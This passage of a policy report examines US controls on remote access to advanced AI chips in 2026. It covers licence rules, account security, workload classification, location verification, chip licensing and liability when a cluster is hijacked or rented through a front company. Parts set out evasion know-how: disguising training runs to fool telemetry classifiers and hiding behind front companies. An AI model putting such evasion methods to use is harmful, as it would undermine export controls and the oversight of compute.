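A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if nobody suspects a Chinese customer. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other officials. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the companies involved file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

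The table applies the two duties to some invented cases. "Large" means above 12 million TPP.

| Where the chips go | Operator's headquarters | Main customer | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Singapore | Malaysian university | Yes, because of the destination |
| Malaysia | United States | Malaysian university | No, but monthly reports |
| Malaysia | United States | Large Chinese developer | Yes, because of the customer |
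| Japan | Japan | Large Chinese developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japan | Japan | Small Chinese developer | No |
| United States | United States | Large Chinese developer | Apparently not, because nothing is exported |

The destination requirement partly makes up for the weakness against front companies. A Singapore front that wants to own chips in Malaysia needs a licence even if no one can identify its real owner, so officials have a chance to ask about the front before the chips arrive. But a front that only rents computing time does not receive the chips. If it rents from an exempt American operator in Malaysia, or from a Japanese operator in Japan, its identity matters only under section 744.24, which has a knowledge test.

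The last row leaves out the direct rentals described earlier, such as ByteDance's use of Oracle's chips in the United States. This makes some sense because American investigators can easily investigate an American provider. But a Chinese developer that lost access to a cluster in Malaysia could lawfully rent an identical one in Texas.

Smugglers and front companies may also move to countries outside the list. The Commerce Department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It could respond by restricting imports from those countries, adding licence requirements or lowering their status in the export-control system, and it could put individual companies on the Entity List.

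### Arguments for and against

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the government aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This may matter later, because the Bureau has to interpret and enforce a rule it did not write.

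*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, describes the case that Anthropic and others make for tighter controls. They believe that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, and that whoever develops such systems first could gain a decisive lead. They also argue that if the United States wants to slow its own developers for safety, it has to slow China's at the same time. On this view, letting Chinese companies rent the chips they cannot buy would defeat the purpose of the export controls.

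The opposing camp includes Jensen Huang, who ran NVIDIA until November 2026. Its members see self-improving AI as another step in normal development. They argue that stricter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner and give up the influence the US gains from China's dependence on American chips. This argument is stronger for remote access than for exports, because ending a rental is easier than reversing a sale.

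Rhodium Group estimated that with strict enforcement, the United States would have about 12 times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies could use, compared with about six times otherwise. The estimate combines the remote-access rule with a crackdown on smuggling and an end to licences for H200 exports to China, so the rule alone would have a smaller effect. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if China struggled to expand its own chip production and five if it succeeded. Controls on rented chips would therefore matter most over the next few years.

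The study also considers a deal that would let Chinese companies rent American computing power through the largest US cloud providers. The ratio would then fall to between three and five by 2030. The deal would give China more computing power, but American companies would have a record of who used it. Rhodium Group thinks either policy would first require closing off smuggling and unregulated rentals, and it expects the government to choose a policy between the two.

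Chinese developers have the most to lose. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that they face the rule just as American AI companies are making their models' abilities harder to copy. The two pressures reinforce each other because a developer that cannot learn from a stronger model's answers may need more computing power of its own.

Other critics doubt the government's evidence and its ability to enforce the rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the Bureau gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries and did not show whether new licences would prevent more diversion than better enforcement of the old ones. The objection is fair in light of the Megaspeed investigation, where officials could have used their existing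 powers much sooner.

An honest data-center operator in Thailand now needs a licence to expand, even if all its customers are Thai, while an American competitor there only needs to report. This exemption favours companies that US authorities can supervise more easily, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage in five countries whose governments want their own data-center industries. The US will need those governments' help, because the rule relies on company registers and investigations that only they can provide.

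### What Congress could add

The Remote Access Security Act would give the government firmer legal authority over remote access. The bill would amend the export-control statute so that officials could regulate remote access to a controlled item as they regulate its export. They would no longer have to identify an export or transfer of the chip first, and they could regulate a foreign company's use of chips that had never left the United States. A law would also be harder for a later administration to withdraw than an interim rule.

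The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it had not become law when the Bureau's rule took effect in November. In early December Congress was still considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defense bill.

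## Which technical measures can tie computing to its real user?

Under the remote-access rule, operators are expected to find out who is using their chips, but the rule doesn't specify how. Some tools are ordinary account security measures that a provider could switch on today. Others monitor what the chips are doing, and the least developed are checks that would be built into the chips themselves. The table lists them roughly in order of readiness. None of them can prove that a customer's stated identity is true, which still requires document and company checks.

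| Measure | State in late 2026 | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger logins and short-lived credentials | Widely available | Making sure the holder operates the account | A holder who shares access on purpose |
| Quotas, spending limits, launch approval | Available, but settings vary | Limiting the damage from a stolen login | Theft of chips that are already running |
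| Workload classification | Tested on up to eight chips at once | Deciding which computing to add up | Who the user is |
| Record matching between providers | Proposed | Adding up one user's computing | One user behind several names |
| Attestation and location checks | Available for some chips | Confirming that the chips are real and where they should be | Who rents them |
| Chip licences that expire | Proposed | Stopping a chip after its sale | Who rents it while the licence lasts |
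| Proof of training | Proposed | Checking what a developer says it trained | On whose behalf it did so |

### Securing the account

Many services ask for a six-digit code as well as a password. A criminal can get around this by setting up a fake login page and passing the code the victim types there to the real site within seconds. Hardware security keys and passkeys resist this attack. The user's device holds a secret key and uses it to sign a random number from the site together with the site's address, so the real site rejects a signature made for the fake address.

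The largest cloud providers have begun to require a second login step. In 2024 Amazon started requiring one for the root user, the login with complete control of an account. Microsoft began enforcing one on its Azure management website that October, and Google announced a similar plan in November. These rules also allow weaker methods such as codes. Microsoft's researchers estimated in 2023 that a second step cut the risk of a break-in by about 99 percent among the business accounts they studied, and by almost as much when the password had already leaked.

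That estimate covers people signing in, but many thefts of computing power involve the access keys that programs use. The hospital's intruder and the one who started the eight-A100 server both found credentials in public files, and a second step at the login page does not protect those credentials. Replacing permanent keys with temporary ones is safer. A program can prove to the provider which machine it runs on and receive a credential that expires after an hour or so. Most copies that end up in public files would then expire before anyone found them. A fast intruder could still use a fresh copy. The intruder who started the eight-A100 server gained administrator powers in under ten minutes.

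Binding a credential to a device helps tie computing to its real user. The provider accepts the credential only with a fresh signature from the device's security chip, so a copy does not work on another computer. However, an intruder who controls the device can still send requests from it.

Account limits matter most when a thief gets past the login. Even a quota of eight H100s would let a patient thief fine-tune a model like Covenant-72B, though not carry out a large training run. Spending limits are often weaker than they sound, because many budget tools only send a warning and billing data can arrive hours late.

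A provider could also require fresh approval before a large cluster starts, for example from two named employees whenever a request exceeds 256 chips. This would annoy customers whose software starts and stops servers all day, though they could approve a daily maximum in advance. No large provider appears to require this approval from all customers.

Most of these settings are the customer's responsibility. Heim and colleagues explain that providers usually secure the buildings, machines and network, and leave customers to decide who can log in. They think good practice on both sides protects well against most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly fails against state-backed hackers. The known thieves of computing power have mostly been opportunists, so better defaults would probably prevent many thefts.

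### Recognising what the chips are doing

After a customer logs in, a provider can compare the chips' activity with what the customer said it would do. Training is recognisable because it involves extra steps. Running a finished model takes only a forward pass, which turns input into output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then updates the parameters. It therefore uses more energy per token, and power dips briefly during each update because the chips are mostly moving data in and out of memory.

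In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari took readings every second from nine of the counters built into NVIDIA's chips, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Reading the counters does not slow the customer's program, whereas a more detailed tool that another team used made programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

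Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training as other work. A classifier trained only on ordinary programs missed some disguises completely, but after training on examples of a disguise, it detected every later use. It averaged 95 percent against unfamiliar disguises, but between 43 and 87 percent when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. It detected at least 99.6 percent of training spread over several chips, which was much harder to hide because the chips exchange data in characteristic patterns. That is promising for large runs, although the biggest test used only eight chips.

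False alarms are a more practical problem. The classifier mistook about 3 percent of other work for training, so a provider checking 10,000 jobs that involved no training would wrongly flag about 300. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if mistakes led to reports to a regulator. They suggested asking large customers to declare their work and investigating when the measurements didn't match the declarations. In their interviews, six commercial providers said they often collected this kind of data already.

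The method also depends on accurate counter readings. A cloud customer usually can't falsify them because it controls only its own programs, but a company that owns its chips could feed the monitor false readings. A customer that rents whole machines and installs its own operating system might be able to do the same.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the counters by measuring from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and took ten million readings a second. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished between training a model, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

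Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training in four disguises. When the classifier had learned from every disguise except the one being tested, it caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The hardest to detect combined ordinary use of a model with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. The classifier caught it between 48 and 88 percent of the time, which rose to at least 98 percent after they added a rule that looked for the dip in power.

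These results come from a single chip. A regulator would need access to the building, probes that the owner could not tamper with, and probably staff on site. However, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. If the same losses applied to a run that normally takes 32,000 H100s, the developer would need between 45,000 and 104,000 to finish on time. The extra chips would add to the bill, though this would deter a thief less because the victim pays.

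Classification can expose a hijacking when the work does not suit the customer. For example, Rahman and Tajdari's recordings include 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining, which a hospital has no reason to do. But neither classifier is designed to distinguish training a recommendation system from training a language model, so neither would be enough to determine who qualifies for the exception in the remote-access rule.

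### Matching records between providers

Once providers can recognise training, they need a way to add up how much of it each customer does. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report large jobs under customer codes instead of names. Each report would need to include the customer's code, the job's dates, the number and speed of operations, and how much data the job exchanged with other jobs, but not the model, the training data or the program.

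The codes need some care. If every provider applied the same public formula to a company's tax number, anyone could apply it to all possible tax numbers and recover the names. Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggested, uses secret keys instead. Let h be a number derived from the customer's tax number, and let two providers have secret keys a and b. The first provider computes h^a and sends it to the second, which raises it to the power b. For the second provider's list, they do this in the opposite order. A customer on both lists produces the same result twice:

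(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

The providers use a kind of arithmetic in which working backwards from h^a to h is impractical, so the other names stay hidden.

This would catch the developer who used its own name at five providers. Seferis and Fist's test of speed would also flag any customer able to complete a frontier run within about three years. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take that long on about 2,600 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied almost 6,000 customers of that size, so the inspectors would need a way to choose among them. Seferis and Fist have not tested their scheme on real records.

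Front companies' codes would not match, so the main clue would be the data passing between sites. Seferis and Fist expect regular exchanges, which would be easy to recognise, but Kryś and colleagues point out that a developer could vary the timing.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take unrealistic control over computers in general. This is a good argument against rules on small amounts of computing, but it is less persuasive for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs tens of thousands of chips even if the work is split among accounts in many names.

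### Proving which chip did the work

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and state. The chip contains a secret key, with a certificate that traces back to the manufacturer. A checker sends the chip a random number, which stops anyone from replaying an old answer. The chip signs that number together with a description of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and the checker compares the description with the manufacturer's approved versions.

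NVIDIA offers attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of chips. According to NVIDIA, a small program on each server collects the signed evidence and sends it to the company for checking, daily or on request. The service monitors chips from the Hopper generation onwards, but attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200.

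Confidential computing, which isolates a workload from the provider, can extend the signed statement to the customer's software by including a fingerprint of the program's code. A developer might then prove, without revealing its model, that it had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues considered such uses possible but not yet proven in commercial service. The check would still not detect a thief who runs an approved program on a genuine chip.

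A smuggler with physical access to a chip might also be able to extract its key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip that can prove its identity can also give evidence of its location. A "landmark" server at a known place sends it a message and times the signed reply. The signal has to travel there and back, so:

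maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. At 300 kilometres per millisecond, the speed of light in empty space, the limit would be 750 kilometres. Both limits rule out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, but not Singapore, about 300 kilometres away.

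An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot seem to be in Kuala Lumpur unless someone has moved its key to a machine there. A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the network may be busy.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that delay-based checks are the most promising way to verify a chip's location. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It should also be fairly cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that it would need only a firmware update and fewer than 500 landmark servers for good accuracy worldwide.

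Estimates of the accuracy of location verification vary. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, gives a median of about 60 miles, or roughly one millisecond of round-trip delay in fibre. CSET estimates 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is usually enough to identify the country but not the data center. CSET also notes that the method cannot show who is using a chip.

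On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. Customers audited by the Bureau of Industry and Security can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the software assesses location from server data and communication delays. NVIDIA has not given a start date, a list of affected chips or a penalty for refusing. The service covers over 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were Blackwells, they would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, or less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

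**The Chip Security Act**, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory for advanced chips abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Inspections and location checks based on delay would both qualify, and the department would choose between them. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which could give a smuggler time to prepare.

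The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed Foster's account, but its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it easier to believe.

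In early December 2026, the Act was not yet law but was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Three export-control bills had needed only his approval to join the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not released the final text, so it was unclear what would remain of the Act.

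### Licences that expire and records of training

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing but cannot stop it from working. Under a proposal called offline licensing, a chip would run only for a set time or amount of computing before its owner had to load a new signed licence specific to that chip. The chip would not need an internet connection. If Megaspeed's chips had worked this way, the US government could have let their licences lapse when it blacklisted the company, although Megaspeed's honest customers would also have lost their service.

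Other proposals would cap the number of operations a chip can perform or limit how many chips can work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the latter could help enforce rules on cluster size. These ideas are much further from use than location checks. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) support both licences and caps but concede that not all the hardware changes are ready. Some mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. A licence also goes to the chip's owner, which may be a reseller that knows little about its customers.

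Egan and Heim hoped customers would eventually offer proof of training. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of it in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters held in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training, including the data, the settings and regular copies of the partly trained model. An inspector would check that the chips' fingerprints matched those copies, then repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that each copy led to the next.

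The inspector could check a random sample of chips. If 1 percent of a company's chips had taken part in a hidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

This works only if the inspector knows about all the chips, so Shavit also proposed tracking their sale. Repeating 1 percent of a 10^25 FLOP training run would also take 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $170,000 in H100 time at the price assumed earlier.

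A complete training record would cover every site, so it could expose a developer that had split a training run among providers, but it would also contain valuable secrets. Heim and colleagues describe one method of verifying training data that required the developer to share sensitive information with the inspector. Its inventors left a fully private version for later work.

### Privacy, new points of attack and older chips

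Counters that a provider reads once a second contain no code, text or model parameters, but faster measurements could reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered a model's design and parameters from physical signals. Their own classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, so a regulator could require a slower probe. They did not test whether the slower readings would still leak secrets.

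*Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that American law may protect the privacy of usage figures less than that of encrypted content, because the customer has already shared those figures with the provider. Accepting the terms of service may count as consent to monitoring, depending on how specific and clear the terms are.

Each new control also gives attackers a new target. NVIDIA has objected to government mandates with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, answers that the bill forbids kill switches, but the wording it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring them. The objection is much stronger against licensing than against location checks. A hacker who broke into a location service might learn where a company keeps its chips,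 but one who stole the key that signs licences could keep smuggled chips running, and one who blocked new licences could shut down whole data centers.

Older chips are a problem for every hardware measure. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a firmware update could in principle make exported chips locatable. The H100 demonstration supports this, and suggests that Fleet Intelligence lacks attestation for Hopper chips more because of NVIDIA's choices than because of hardware limits. But someone has to install the update, and smugglers won't do so willingly. Investigators could treat a chip that never responds as suspicious, but only if they know it exists, and some honest owners keep their chips offline for security.

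### A hijacked cluster and a front company

Hardware can prove which chip ran which program, and roughly where, but not for whom. Combining the measures helps identify the real user much more when credentials are stolen than when the account holder willingly cooperates. Two invented cases illustrate the difference.

Suppose a drug-design firm rents 512 H100s to run a model that is already trained. A thief infects an engineer's laptop and takes over a session that the engineer opened with a security key. The thief tries to start 2,000 more chips, but the firm's quota prevents it, so the thief starts training a model on the 512 already running. Attestation finds nothing wrong, because the chips are genuine and in the right building. But the classifier detects training, and the firm had declared none. The provider calls the firm, and the firm ends the session.

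If all this takes six hours, the thief gets about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of a 10^25 FLOP run. The provider still does not know who the thief is, but it knows the firm was not the user. The outcome would be worse if the firm often trained models itself, because the theft might look like normal work. The firm could register its approved programs and use attestation to detect any others, but a research team that changes its code every day would have to keep updating the list.

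Suppose a properly registered company in Singapore rents 3,200 H100s in Malaysia for ninety days on behalf of a foreign developer that could not lawfully rent them. The company's employees approve every login and the launch of the cluster. The chips are genuine and in Malaysia. The company has declared that it will train a model, and the classifier identifies the workload as training. If the company rents from several providers in its own name, they can add up its total use. The providers can therefore establish that someone has done about 10^25 FLOP of training on these chips, but every record names the Singapore company instead of the developer.

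Besides login addresses and working hours, another possible clue is the transfer of the trained model. Someone has to collect the model when training ends, and one with 535 billion parameters, like Marin's, takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. The provider could see a transfer of that size without knowing what was in it. However, an honest company with foreign engineers could show all three signs too.

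Training records might reveal more about whether a customer is a front for another developer. A company with six employees and no researchers would struggle to explain how it chose its data or why it changed a setting halfway through training. The real developer could prepare the answers, but it would have to trust both the front company and the inspector with its methods. Even if the explanation were poor, an investigator would still need bank records, emails or an employee willing to talk to identify the developer.

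## Who should be legally responsible when the account holder was not the user?

Even if investigators never find the real user, someone has to pay for the computing, and a regulator may want to penalise whoever should have prevented the misuse. Two invented cases show why one rule is unlikely to suit every situation.

An intruder takes over a university's cloud account and trains a model on 500 H100s for ten days. The bill is $300,000 at the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. At 40 percent utilisation, the training uses about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

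In the other case, a reseller rents 2,000 H100s from a cloud operator in Malaysia and sublets 1,000 of them to a Singapore company for six months. The company pays its bill of about $11 million on time, but turns out to be a front for a Chinese developer. Supplying that many H100s to such a developer requires a US licence.

### Who could have prevented it?

A common principle in the law of civil wrongs is to place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if someone else is more to blame. Moore, in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, applies this principle to online crime and adds that it matters how much an intermediary can know about how its service is used.

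| Party | Control | Knowledge | Ability to pay | Likely effect of liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief or hidden user | Directs the computing | Complete | Unknown, and often abroad | Deters only those who expect to be caught |
| Hijacked customer | Its own logins, keys and spending settings | Its normal use and its bills | Often limited | More care with credentials |
| Reseller | Choice of tenants; can cut them off | Has dealt with the tenant | Varies widely | Closer checks, or resellers with few assets |
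| Cloud provider | Quotas, default settings, shutdown | Patterns across many accounts, but not its customers' customers | Usually good | Better detection, or refusal of risky customers |
| Chip seller | Mostly ends at the sale | The buyer, but rarely the tenant | Usually good | More care in choosing buyers |

The intruder and the Chinese developer are the most to blame, and they should be liable if anyone can find them. The university could have protected its login better, and it would have less reason to do so if it never had to pay anything. But it may never have faced such a theft before, while its provider has seen many and can stop 500 chips from starting. The provider is therefore probably the least-cost avoider for most of this loss.

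In the resale case, the reseller was best placed to prevent the misuse, because it negotiated with the front and could have asked where the $11 million was coming from. The operator could have asked the reseller about its largest tenants, but would have had to rely on the reseller's answers.

The chip maker could not have prevented the misuse of the university's login. It is more responsible when it sells to a doubtful buyer, as NVIDIA's critics say it did with Megaspeed, but it cannot supervise every customer that buyer later accepts.

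### Who pays now?

Computer-crime law covers the intruder. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, and it generally lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. The university has lost that much, but it still needs to find a defendant who can pay. Computer-crime law applies poorly to the front because the reseller gave it the login. Prosecutors would be more likely to charge the front with fraud or an export violation.

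Under its contract, the university usually has to pay the bill. The customer agreement of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes customers responsible for everything done under their accounts, including by intruders, unless Amazon's breach of the agreement caused it. The June 2026 version generally limits the damages either side can owe the other to what the customer paid for the service over the previous twelve months. That limit does not apply to usage charges, so a university that normally spends $50,000 a year could still owe $300,000. Amazon can also charge interest of 1.5 percent a month on late payments, or $4,500 a month on this bill. If the intruder also used the chips to attack someone who then sued Amazon, the university might have to cover Amazon's legal costs.

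The same agreement forbids resale, so a reseller needs separate terms. It also treats customers as having done whatever they allow others to do with the service, and requires customers to suspend any end user they find breaking the rules. Under terms like these, the operator in Malaysia could hold the reseller responsible for the front's conduct, even if the reseller had been deceived.

Providers sometimes waive charges after a theft, but victims cannot count on it. A customer's post on Google's developer forum, *Final denial on the $13,946 unauthorized Gemini charges* (2026), describes three refusals in one week. Google first found no evidence of abuse, then held the account holder responsible even if someone had stolen the credentials, and finally called the usage valid. In another case, a thief ran up $82,314 in charges in two days, and Tom's Hardware reports that a Google representative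 cited the company's "shared responsibility" model. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) reports that two other victims spoke to a reporter and received refunds after the article appeared. Google kept its policy of automatically raising customers' spending limits.

These disputes concern stolen access to AI models. A university with a hijacked cluster would have no stronger claim under terms like Amazon's.

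Such terms can weaken a provider's reasons to prevent theft. If the 500 chips would otherwise have stood idle, running them for ten days might cost about $17,000 in electricity, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so collecting $300,000 would be very profitable. If paying customers were waiting for the chips, waiving the bill would cost the provider much more. In either case, a provider that insists on full payment risks losing the university as a customer.

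Export law may leave nobody within reach to punish. The November 2026 rule depends on what a supplier knows, so if a front deceived both the reseller and the operator, both might escape liability. The university and its provider might escape it too, because they did not know about the intruder.

### What happened when banks had to pay?

Payment law protects victims much better. In the United States, a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges cannot exceed $50. For a consumer's stolen debit card, the limit is $50 if the owner reports the loss within two business days of discovering it, and usually $500 after that. Someone who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more. The rising debit-card limits give people a reason to report quickly without exposing them to a ruinous bill for a short delay.

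The rules for business bank transfers are a closer comparison, because universities are not consumers. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, a bank generally bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer. It can shift the loss to the customer if they had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. A similar rule for cloud computing might let a provider charge the university for stolen computing power only if the provider had offered reasonable protection, such as a spending limit that blocks new servers once it is reached.

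Banks that must cover fraud losses may suffer less fraud without spending more on security. Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics* compares American and British banks in the early years of cash machines. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card payment unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could often insist that their systems were secure and blame the customer. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud. In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls the economist Hal Varian's suggestion that British banks became careless because they were shielded from the losses. With only two countries to compare, other differences between them could also have played a part.

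Moore found a similar pattern in complaints to the FBI. In 2023, people reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries usually bear the cost, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which victims usually do. The average loss was about $1,600 in the first group and $38,000 in the second. But the two groups differ in more than who bears the cost. Fake investments and forged business invoices can involve huge sums whoever is liable, and people whose bank has refunded them have less reason to complain to the FBI.

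A recent British policy provides better evidence. Since October 2024, banks and other payment companies have had to reimburse most consumers tricked into sending money to criminals, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that the value of these scams fell by about 21 percent from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year. Payment companies spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration.

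The receiving banks are especially relevant because they had accepted the criminals, or people working for them, as customers. Once the banks had to share the losses, they had a new reason to look for accounts that existed to collect stolen money. One payment company told the evaluators that the requirement was the main reason for its new investment in fraud controls. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

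The evaluation covers only the first year and cannot separate the policy's effects from those of other changes. Some criminals may have switched to payments outside the policy's scope, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, objects that the method misses scams that victims report late. The regulator, the PSR, notes that its figures exclude business payments, so the results may not apply to a university.

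A limit on the university's bill would still be a sensible reform. The university could pay the first few thousand dollars, and more if it had ignored repeated warnings. The provider would cover the rest, which would give it a direct reason to question a sudden request for 500 chips. The limit would do nothing about the front company, which pays its bill in full. No victim in that case has a loss that the law can transfer to the reseller, so the government would have to create a penalty to make the reseller check its customers more carefully.

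### Duties that pass down the resale chain

The dormant US proposal of 2024 would have made American cloud companies responsible for their foreign resellers. The law firm DWT points out that the government would have had no direct way to enforce the identification rules against those resellers. The yearly certificates would have included figures on how often a reseller could not verify a foreign customer and how often it refused to open an account. These figures could help identify resellers that deserve a closer look, such as one with thousands of new customers and no failed checks.

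When computing power is resold, the operator could require the reseller to name any tenant with more than, say, 500 chips. If the reseller feared that the operator would steal its clients, it could give the names to an independent record keeper that would release them only to a regulator. No jurisdiction appears to impose such a duty on the whole resale chain, although US chip-export licences already require Chinese buyers to screen their customers.

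Many who commented on the 2024 proposal thought identity checks would fail. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include large American cloud companies, said malicious users would easily pass them with compromised credentials or a stolen identity. It cited a warning from a presidential advisory committee that the market for false identities would grow to meet the demand. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that state-backed hackers would use legitimate credentials to pose as Americans. IST (2024), a security think tank, expected such hackers to recruit American "strawman subscribers" to open accounts for them.

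These objections are convincing for hijacked accounts like the university's, but less so for large tenants. A strawman account holder is at least a real person whom investigators can question, and a front company that wants 1,000 chips has to explain its business and where its money comes from. CCIA and the Chamber also represent companies that would bear the cost of the checks.

According to Voci, another problem is that foreign cloud companies generally do not verify identities and that cloud computing, unlike banking, has no international standard for doing so. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, warned in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that law-abiding foreign customers might leave American providers. It said France, for example, might use the rules to justify further restrictions on American clouds.

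The risk is serious for small accounts, which customers can move easily. It is smaller for clusters of American chips, because US export rules can still apply when a foreign company operates the chips. Voci suggested exempting customers from countries that have free-trade agreements with the United States. That would reduce the burden on honest customers, but it would also have exempted the Singaporean front in the resale case, because Singapore has such an agreement.

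### Disclosure of owners

The United States has largely abandoned its attempt to build a national register of company owners. From January 2024, tens of millions of companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), although court orders interrupted the requirement. On August 14, 2026, the Treasury made permanent its 2025 exemption for American companies, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and only about owners who are not US persons. FinCEN also plans to delete information that US persons have already filed.

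A later government might be able to restore the register. In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that Congress had the power to require these reports, though in August 2026 the challengers were still asking the Supreme Court to review the decision. But if the deletion goes ahead, the government would have to collect most of the information again.

Banks still have a separate duty to identify the owners of their business customers. Since February 2026 they have had to do this only when a company first opens an account, when they learn something that casts doubt on its answers, or when their own risk procedures call for another check. A cloud provider that relies on a customer's bank account as evidence of good standing may therefore miss a later change of owner.

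The Singapore front company would probably never have filed in the United States, because it had no reason to register there. The operator would have to ask the company who owns it and compare the answer with Singapore's records. That check might expose a careless front, but not one whose registered owner is a friend of the real owner.

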